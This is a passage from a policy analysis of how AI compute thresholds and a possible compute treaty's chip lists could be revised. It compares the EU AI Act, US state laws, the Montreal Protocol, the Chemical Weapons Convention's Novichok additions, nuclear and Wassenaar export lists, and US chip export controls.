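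The law gives the department unusually detailed instructions. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature, recognised standards, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets these criteria well, so the criteria may discourage the department from recommending a measure based on capability. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

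An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given officials more power by letting a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but he objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, so the veto is not good evidence that he opposed letting an agency set the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 operations with a test of how much the computation cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, and a general rulemaking power does not normally let an agency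 replace a number the legislature chose, so changing it would most likely take another act. The amendments show that legislators can revise a definition quickly when they and the governor agree, although the law had not yet taken effect and no developer had organised its work around the old wording.

### The four designs compared

All four laws allow their thresholds to be raised or lowered. They differ in who decides and in how much has to happen before a new threshold applies.

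| Law | Who decides | Evidence to consider | Timing | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Algorithmic and hardware progress; expert advice | No deadline to act, then up to six months for objections | Parliament or Council |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of commerce, after consulting other officials | No fixed list | Regular updates as needed | The president |
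| SB 53 | California legislature | Yearly report on technology, research and standards | Advice due every year; no deadline for a vote | Either chamber; the governor by veto |
| RAISE Act | New York legislature, most likely | No fixed list for legislators | The time needed to pass a bill | Either chamber; the governor by veto |

The 10^26 FLOP figure has stayed the same since October 2023, first in the executive order and then in the state laws. If g was 3 throughout, a treaty meant to hold capability at the 2023 level would have needed to cut its limit to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. Leaving the figure unchanged is easier to defend in laws meant to cover only the most advanced models.

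Only the EU's experience gives much evidence about how officials use the power to change a threshold. The US executive order lasted less than 15 months, and California's first report was not yet due in December 2026. By then, the European Commission had held its power for more than two years. Governments and outside experts had asked it to act, and it could have done so without new legislation.

Several things may explain the delay. The Act set no deadline, and a change would have unsettled companies already preparing to comply. There was also a good argument against raising the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described how more efficient training and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, were undermining compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1, for example, was already below the EU's threshold.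 Raising it to 10^26 would have excluded more models of this kind and left the Commission to designate any dangerous ones individually, which LexisNexis said it had too few resources to do.

The Commission could also wait without making the law less strict. While the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, growing training runs bring more models under the Act, which mainly burdens developers and the regulator's staff. Under a treaty that uses a compute limit to cap capability, the same delay would allow increasingly dangerous models each year. Drafters who borrow the EU's procedure would therefore need to add a deadline for the revision body to decide on a new limit. California's yearly deadline would not be enough, because it applies only to the department's advice, which the legislature can ignore.

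## Tightening numerical limits under the Montreal Protocol

The European Commission has not changed its compute threshold, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol have used a similar power many times. The 1987 treaty controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halons, which put out fires. The Protocol caps each country's production and consumption of them, and the parties can lower the caps through a decision, called an adjustment, that binds all of them without ratification. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018.

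### From expert assessment to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out the procedure for adjusting the limits, which must be based on assessments made under Article 6. That article requires the parties to review the control measures at least every four years, and panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to them beforehand. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, explains why these reports carry weight. The technology panel brings together companies that use the chemicals and companies that make substitutes. Once the panel has found that a workable substitute exists, a government can no longer refuse a cut on the grounds that there is none, and has to agree or openly defend a narrow interest.

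The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which in practice means that no government formally objects. They may vote only if those efforts fail. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then notifies all parties of the decision. The new limit binds every party six months after the date of that notice, unless the decision sets another date. A party that voted against the change has no right to opt out.

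DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found it "astonishing" that scholars had written so little about this procedure. The procedure uses neither ratification nor opt-outs, the usual arrangements in environmental treaties.

The wait has been longer than six months because the period runs from the notice, not from the decision. The parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The adjustments from the Copenhagen meeting, which ended on 25 November 1992, took effect almost ten months later, on 22 September 1993. A compute treaty could save two to four months by counting from the day of the decision. It would still take a year in total, with six months' notice of a proposal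 and six months before the change binds.

The same procedure covers the conversion factors behind the limits. Each ozone-depleting chemical has an "ozone depleting potential", a weight that lets officials add up different chemicals by the damage they do. In 1995 the parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. This made little difference to the limit on methyl bromide, because that limit is a percentage of each country's own past use and the weight applies equally to past and current use. A compute limit is a fixed number of operations, so a new conversion rule for number formats would directly change how much computation it allows. The Protocol makes changing a weight as difficult as changing a limit, and a compute treaty could do the same for its conversion rules.

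### A vote the parties have never needed

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment that went to a vote needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Even a few countries could therefore block an adjustment if they accounted for more than half of consumption. Cancelling the treaty's planned cut in CFCs required broader support than deepening it. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018).

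In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with a double majority, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990). An adjustment still needs support from two-thirds of the parties voting, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. To qualify in 1990, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and halons per person a year. It could then delay compliance by ten years.

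Suppose that 120 parties vote, of which 80 are developing countries under Article 5 and 40 are not. If all 80 developing countries vote in favour, they reach two-thirds by themselves, but the adjustment fails unless at least 21 of the other 40 also vote for it. Twenty of those 40 could therefore block an adjustment that the other 100 parties support.

DeSombre points out that the change made it easier to act without the consent of some important states, since large consumers' votes no longer counted for more than anyone else's. Developing countries gained a collective veto. The same amendment created a fund to pay their extra costs. The parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. It is hard to tell how much of developing countries' support was due to the voting rule and how much to the money.

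The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. Gehring found that they had adopted every adjustment by consensus up to the time he wrote. President George W. Bush described the September 2007 decision on a later group of chemicals as a consensus between developed and developing nations. There also seems to be no record of a vote on the adjustments agreed at Quito in 2018.

Governments may have compromised because they knew they could lose a vote, or they may have agreed with one another anyway. Gehring suspects that the procedure went "a step too far", since the parties had never used the vote and he found no other treaty that had copied the procedure. This is a serious gap in the evidence for anyone designing a compute treaty, because the Protocol's history does not show whether a major power would obey a numerical limit it had voted against.

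Consensus also spared the parties a legal dispute over which majority rule would apply to a contested vote. The London Amendment, which changed that rule, bound only the states that ratified it, and only some parties had done so when the Copenhagen meeting opened, about three months after the amendment entered into force. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints both versions of the rule side by side. Drafters of a compute treaty can avoid the problem by settling the voting rule before signature.

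### How far the parties have tightened the limits

The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Within five years, the parties had used adjustments to replace this with a phase-out by 1996, with exceptions only for uses they agreed were essential. The table gives some of the main changes. Percentages are of each country's baseline year, and the limits apply to industrial countries except in the last row.

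| Chemicals | Earlier limit | Meeting | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 50% by 1999 | London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| CFCs | Zero by 2000 | Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994; zero from 1996 |
| Halons | Zero by 2000 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1994 |
| Methyl bromide | 50% from 2005; zero from 2010 | Montreal, 1997 | 50% from 2001; zero from 2005 |
| HCFCs in developing countries | Freeze from 2016; zero from 2040 | Montreal, 2007 | Freeze from 2013; zero from 2030 |

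The last row concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as less damaging replacements for CFCs. The 2007 decision shows how detailed one adjustment can be. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007), it brought developing countries' freeze forward by three years and their end date forward by a decade, and added cuts in 2015, 2020 and 2025. Industrial countries had to cut their use to 25% of the baseline from 2010, 10% from 2015 and zero from 2020. Both groups kept a small allowance for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners.

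With that one decision the parties set limits for more than 20 years ahead, so they did not have to reopen the question before each step. *Climate action whose time is here*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, argues that binding schedules of this kind gave industry the confidence to invest. The parties could still revise limits when circumstances changed. In 1995 they agreed to end the use of methyl bromide by 2010, and two years later they moved the date to 2005, though they could exempt critical uses.

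### New substances need an amendment

An adjustment can change only the treatment of chemicals that the Protocol already controls. To add a chemical, the parties must adopt an amendment, which states then have to ratify. The 1987 text was less clear. It referred to the ordinary amendment procedure but also provided that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted the two-thirds provision.

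The Copenhagen meeting adjusted the limits on CFCs and halons, and these adjustments bound every party from September 1993. The meeting also adopted an amendment to control HCFCs, methyl bromide and one other group of chemicals. The amendment could not enter into force before January 1994, and then only if 20 states had ratified it. By September 1999, 99 of the Protocol's 170 parties had joined the amendment, according to DeSombre's figures.

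Successive amendments leave the parties with different obligations. Gehring reports that in November 2004 the amendments of 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999 were in force for 175, 164, 121 and 84 of the Protocol's 188 parties respectively. The 1999 amendment added only one chemical, bromochloromethane, but did not enter into force until 2002, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

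The Protocol puts pressure on states that do not accept new controls. Parties must ban trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties, and since the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. A meeting of the parties can make an exception if the state complies with the controls anyway. A compute treaty could borrow this rule by denying AI chips to any state that has neither accepted an amendment nor enacted its equivalent in national law.

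Once an amendment has brought a chemical under control, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment, as they did with HCFCs and methyl bromide. But an adjustment does little to constrain a party that never ratified the amendment, because that party has no limit on the chemical to adjust.

The Kigali Amendment shows how long the slower procedure can take. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted to replace CFCs because they do not harm the ozone layer, but which are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol in 2009, governments adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019, according to The Indian Express's *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026).

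Some of the largest economies joined the Kigali Amendment only after it had entered into force. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) records that the European Union approved it in September 2018, China accepted it on 17 June 2021 and India ratified it in September 2021. The United States ratified it on 31 October 2022, six years after its adoption. allAfrica reports that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not.

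The Kigali Amendment, however, extended the ozone treaty to chemicals that harm the climate rather than the ozone layer. Legislatures had good reason to want a say in that, because it was a bigger change than lowering an existing limit.

### How well the comparison fits compute

Lowering a prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP looks like an adjustment, because the regulated activity stays the same and states have already accepted a numerical limit on it. Extending the treaty from training to the computation that runs finished models would look more like the Kigali Amendment, because governments would take on a new kind of duty. Under the Protocol's model, states would also have to ratify any wider definition of restricted research, whereas the MIRI drafts let officials modify that definition.

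Under the Montreal Protocol, some changes to counting rules need ratification and others do not. The London Amendment changed the definition of "production" to exclude recycled chemicals and those used up entirely in making other chemicals, and states had to ratify that change. A meeting of the parties could adjust the weight of each chemical without ratification. The same division in a compute treaty would let a revision body change the conversion between number formats but not decide whether post-training counts. That may be too strict, because developers could find a training technique that escapes the definition long before states had ratified a new one.

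The comparison with AI compute is weakest on technical progress. DeSombre notes that when negotiations began, CFCs had no obvious replacement and industry expected any replacement to be expensive. But substitutes soon appeared, often from the companies that had made the old chemicals, and better substitutes made each further cut cheaper. The chemical maker DuPont and an American industry association called for international regulation. US companies already faced restrictions at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Those with substitutes to sell also stood to gain customers abroad.

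The nearest equivalent in AI to a substitute chemical is a method that gets the same capability from a smaller training run, but the resulting model is just as dangerous. Technical progress therefore makes a lower limit more necessary but no easier to accept. Specialised systems, such as tools for medical diagnosis, could do some of the work of general models, but a company or government that wants the most capable general model will not see them as a replacement.

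A compute limit also differs from the limit on CFCs in having no end point. Once the CFC limit reached zero, only exemptions were left to tighten. The parties to the Protocol adjusted its limits at seven meetings in 28 years, with at least 21 months between adjustments. At g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls almost sevenfold in 21 months. A compute treaty would need adjustments far more often than the Protocol's parties have ever made them, unless each decision set a schedule of future cuts, as the one on HCFCs did.

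Gehring thinks states accepted binding majority decisions because the political risk was small. Negotiators knew which chemicals were involved and expected them to disappear in the foreseeable future. Losing a vote on CFCs raised costs for some of a country's industries. If a government believed that losing a vote on compute meant surrendering a military advantage to a rival, it would have a much stronger motive to ignore the result or leave the treaty.

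Cheating would also matter more under a compute treaty than under the Montreal Protocol. DeSombre describes a thriving black market in ozone-depleting chemicals, which she considered a side effect of the controls and probably not fatal to them. Smuggled CFCs can delay the recovery of the ozone layer, but the damage grows with the quantity, so a treaty that most countries obey still achieves most of its purpose. But one illegal training run could produce the system that a compute treaty is meant to prevent.

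Chemicals are also easier to measure than training compute. Countries report how much they produce, import and export, and scientists can compare some of those reports with the gases they find in the air. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes concern around the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali that reported emissions of one gas, HFC-23, differed from estimates based on atmospheric monitoring. Scientists could find the discrepancy because the gas leaves evidence that no government controls. A training run on a small cluster leaves no comparable evidence. Even if a revision body had an accurate count of the run's operations, it would still have to estimate how much capability they yield.

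## Updating lists of controlled items

Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment that states must ratify. A compute treaty would need a faster way to add items, because manufacturers release new chips every year or two. Inspectors would enforce a cap on training by finding and monitoring the chips the treaty lists, so they would not check a chip missing from the list, however low the cap was.

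Koopmanschap and Barten point out that any compute threshold must specify which chip types to track. Their analysis covers AI accelerators, the specialised chips in large data centres, but not consumer graphics cards or general-purpose processors. That boundary may not last, because better training methods make weaker hardware more useful. Of the eight proposals they compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on chips not made for AI.

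A treaty also needs a list of the equipment that makes chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. But as the compute needed for a violation falls, simpler chips become sufficient for one, and a secret factory becomes more practical. Inspectors would then have to track more kinds of equipment. Only two of the eight proposals include export controls on this equipment.

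The MIRI draft adds a list of approved training techniques and a definition of restricted research, which Scher and colleagues expect may eventually expand to other areas. No government has kept a list like that, but governments have decades of experience with lists of chemicals, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes its schedules

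The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 parties and an agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to harm people or animals, whether or not it is listed, a principle known as the general-purpose criterion. The schedules do not define chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), so an outdated schedule weakens inspection but does not narrow the ban.

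The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* gives criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have made or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for another reason, such as closely resembling a chemical already listed. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large quantities for peaceful purposes. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. The parties must take these criteria into account, but the annex does not require a chemical to meet all of them.

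AI chips would fit only the equivalent of Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and most of their uses are lawful and commercial. A compute treaty would have to list chips by how much they can contribute to a large training run, because it could not use the absence of civilian demand as a criterion.

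Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amendments and a quicker one for some changes to the annexes. An amendment needs a special conference at which a majority of all parties vote in favour and none votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Paragraph 4 allows the quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and requires it for any change to the Annex on Chemicals. A few sensitive provisions cannot be changed through the quicker procedure, including the detailed rules on challenge inspections, which let one party demand an inspection on another's territory at short notice.

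Under paragraph 5, any party may propose a change. The Director-General circulates the proposal and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of the proposal's receipt. All parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, and it binds them all 180 days later unless the council or the conference has chosen another period. A proposal that nobody opposes therefore takes about a year to become binding.

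If a state objects to a proposal, the decision goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, which can vote by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. The objection does not exempt the state that made it, and it does not by itself defeat the proposal, whereas a single rejection defeats an amendment under the treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

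Because the criteria for the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are in its Annex on Chemicals, the parties could change them by the same quick procedure they use to change the schedules. The drafters of a compute treaty could prevent this by putting the criteria in the main text. Officials who wanted to list a new chip would then have to apply criteria they could not rewrite.

### The Novichok additions of 2019

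The parties first changed the schedules after two poisonings in England with a nerve agent that was not on any of them. In March 2018, someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. That June, a couple in nearby Amesbury came into contact with the same kind of agent in a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

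Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. The governments did not try to list the agents when they negotiated the convention, because listing them might have exposed intelligence sources and told other states about a new class of weapon.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. Russia responded by proposing five groups of chemicals, two of which were narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal. The other three were a single additional Novichok, a set of unrelated nerve agents called carbamates that the United States had studied during the Cold War, and a group that some sources had described as alternative Novichok structures. The table shows how the two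 proposals went through the Article XV procedure.

| Step | Deadline | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's decision | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: no recommendation to adopt |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
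| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, after changes |
| Notice to parties | None | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, but Russia "disassociated itself" from the decision, according to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019). McLeish notes in *Use of novichok agents* that no council member had done this before. Disassociating itself allowed Russia to register disagreement without calling for a vote. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2019), Russia's ambassador presented his country as an initiator of the effort to extend the schedules. He complained that the joint proposal covered only two families, although Russia had submitted more than 300 pages on several hundred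 compounds, and called the proposal politically motivated.

The council then failed to agree on Russia's proposal, disputing the fifth group, which the OPCW's technical staff thought did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Britain had no substantive objection to the first two groups and accepted the staff's view of the third and fourth, so the published criteria at least narrowed the argument to one item.

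Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* that Russia objected to the joint proposal on 10 April, a few days before the deadline. Sanders-Zakre adds that Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal scientifically substandard and suggested that the Conference consider the two proposals as a package. Burundi's objection kept the Russian proposal under consideration as well. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia then offered to merge the two texts, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted on separate decisions. The two sides kept talking through the summer, and in September Russia dropped the fifth group. The Conference adopted what remained, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

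The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus with one fall of the gavel. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the formal proceedings lasted a few seconds and ended in applause. Two days later, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, the same delegates split over the OPCW's budget, with 106 states in favour, 19 against and 17 abstaining. The main powers were deeply hostile to each other but still agreed on the list. Russia had won two of its additions and could not have counted on defeating the joint proposal in a vote.

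However, the stakes were unusually low because using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. The additions required new declarations and inspections, but no one lost a lawful weapon. By contrast, adding a chip to a compute treaty's list could subject thousands of machines that a company uses every day to inspection. The joint proposal also took 600 days from submission to entry into force. At g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about sixfold in that time.

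Two of the new entries cover large families of Novichoks, but the one Russia added covers a single compound, so its close chemical relatives are still unlisted. Costanzi and Koblentz recommend listing that whole family, another Novichok family and more of the carbamates. The OPCW can inspect for listed chemicals far more easily than for variants that nobody has declared.

The wait before entry into force gave states time to avoid the new duties. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. If Russia finished before the new entries took effect in June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under them. Owners of a newly listed chip could use a similar delay to break up or move their clusters. A compute treaty could limit this by requiring owners to report how many of the chips they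 hold as soon as someone proposes listing them.

The 2019 changes bound every party without further action, but some countries took much longer to update their national lists. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada. ChemRadar (2026) reports that Thailand opened a consultation in May 2026 on a draft that would add the four entries to its list of hazardous substances.

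### Nuclear lists without a treaty

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its lists without a treaty. Supplier countries formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it now has 48 participating governments. They agree on export guidelines by consensus, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes them as INFCIRC/254. The guidelines are political commitments the governments make to one another, so ignoring them does not violate international law.

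Part 1 of the document covers items made especially for nuclear use, and Part 2 covers dual-use items (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Part 1 contains the "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for international inspections in the receiving country. The list includes reactors and plants for reprocessing fuel, separating isotopes and producing heavy water (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Part 2 lists goods such as machine tools and lasers, which ordinary factories also buy.

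Members share information when they refuse an export, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law. In the United States, according to NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses equipment and material, the Energy Department controls technology and assistance, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods.

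The group made its most important update after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had built much of its secret nuclear programme with dual-use imports. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* describes how the members clarified the trigger list in 1992 and added the dual-use list, with some 65 items. The members created this new category of controls without asking any legislature to ratify a treaty.

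Members can take years to adopt changes that the group has agreed. In a 2014 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put into US law dual-use changes agreed in 2005, 2012 and 2013, so the United States, a leading member, took about nine years to adopt at least one of them. The rule also included a December 2009 decision that members had made by "silent approval", a procedure for acting between yearly meetings. The guidelines set no deadline for governments to adopt a new list, whereas Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes a new list binding 180 days after notice.

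A similar group could suit AI hardware, because so few countries make the most advanced chips and the equipment for them. If those countries agreed on a list, they could deny chips to states that had not joined a compute treaty. But a suppliers' group controls only exports, so it could not stop an American company from training a model on chips that never left the United States, or give Chinese inspectors a right to see those chips.

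### Stalemate in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the existing body most like one that would list AI chips. Its members agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, including computers and electronics, and apply them through national export controls. The arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it works by consensus and has no treaty force.

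Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the members have agreed on few significant additions, though they have continued to make smaller changes. Western officials have blamed Russia for blocking proposals, but the talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check who objected to which item.

Governments that wanted stronger controls introduced their own. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some advanced lithography machines that September. Britain added quantum computers and several chip technologies to its controls in April 2024. The United States introduced similar controls in September 2024 and waived licensing for trade with countries that had adopted equivalent rules. In November 2025 the EU updated its common list to include quantum and semiconductor items that the Wassenaar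 members had not agreed on.

These governments consulted one another, so their lists overlap a good deal. But their controls took effect at different times, and buyers could turn to any supplier that had not yet acted. A compute treaty could face the same stalemate if its lists depended on consensus among rivals. National export controls would then be a poor substitute, because a government can block sales with them but cannot use them to inspect chips that a rival already has or makes itself.

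### How chipmakers designed around US limits

The United States has revised its controls on AI chips more often than any international body could easily have done. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse. The rule covered any chip that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips, rather than listing products by name.

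The performance measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length gives a score of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Because halving the bit length typically doubles the speed, a manufacturer can't lower the score just by quoting the speed in a different number format. The A100 also reached the limit on data exchange, or interconnect, which was 600 gigabytes per second.

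NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and later with the H800, a similar version of the H100. The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so the slower interconnect made the two products legal to sell to China, although the H800's score was still more than three times the performance limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

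The Commerce Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after the first rule. It dropped the interconnect limit and restricted every data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also introduced "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more, which for a score of 1,600 means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density rule, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each scored under 4,800.

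Less dense chips fell into a middle category, which exporters could sell to China only after notifying the department. This category began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the first threshold on score and the second on density.

| Chip | Score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
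|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the limits | Allowed |

The H20 had much less processing power than the H800 but more than twice its interconnect speed, which the department no longer limited. Its memory was also faster than the H100's, which made the chip useful for running finished models. In April 2025 the department sent NVIDIA a letter requiring a licence to sell the H20, or other chips with similar memory or interconnect speeds, to China. In July the government said it would grant licences after all.

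In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy further. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The more powerful H200, which scores about 15,800, qualifies for this review. Exporters must also meet conditions such as testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to sales in the United States. Because the government had changed direction several times since April 2025, the licences it was prepared to grant in late 2026 are less certain than the measurements it had chosen to regulate.

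One government made all these changes without needing any other state's consent, and it still took a year to restrict the A800 and H800. An international body would probably be slower. The later changes show that a flexible list can be relaxed as easily as it can be tightened. The United States was balancing security against its companies' sales, and a revision body under a compute treaty would face similar pressure from any member that made chips.

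### Product names, measurements and catch-all clauses

A list can name products, set technical thresholds that cover any product meeting them, or use a catch-all clause that covers unlisted items because of their purpose. Named products are the easiest to recognise. A customs officer can look for an H100, and its owner cannot plausibly claim to doubt that the rule applies. But if the 2022 US export rule had named only the A100 and H100, NVIDIA could have sold the same chips to China under new names without even slowing the interconnect. The Russian-proposed Novichok entry has this weakness because it names one compound and leaves out close variants.

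Defining controlled items by measurements covers products that do not yet exist, but it also gives engineers a precise target to design around. Engineers designed both the H800 and the H20 this way. Officials can make evasion harder by choosing measurements that a designer cannot reduce without making the chip less useful for training. Interconnect speed turned out to be a poor choice as a necessary condition for control, because a chip could lose a third or more of it and still train a large model.

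The choice of measure also affects which clusters inspectors may visit. If the limit were 16 H100-equivalents by processing score alone, a group could own 106 H20s without monitoring, because one H100 equals about 6.7 H20s. Scher and colleagues' draft also has a memory limit, and because each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, 14 of them would be enough to require monitoring.

Catch-all clauses are much harder to design around. The US rule of October 2022 required a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knew they were going into a large supercomputer in China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all to its dual-use guidelines in 2004. These clauses depend on what the seller knows about the buyer, and a buyer can lie or use a front company. They also give officials more discretion, which rivals may distrust in a treaty that allows one state to inspect another.

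A compute treaty's prohibition threshold applies to training runs on any hardware, so it already serves as something close to a catch-all. Someone who broke the cap with unlisted chips would still violate the treaty, just as a Novichok attack violated the Chemical Weapons Convention before 2019. Inspectors use the chip list to decide where to look, so it can be broad and rely mainly on measurements. The treaty could also let officials add a named product at short notice when a manufacturer releases a chip just under the limits, as the Commerce Department did with the H20, while the parties work out better measurements.

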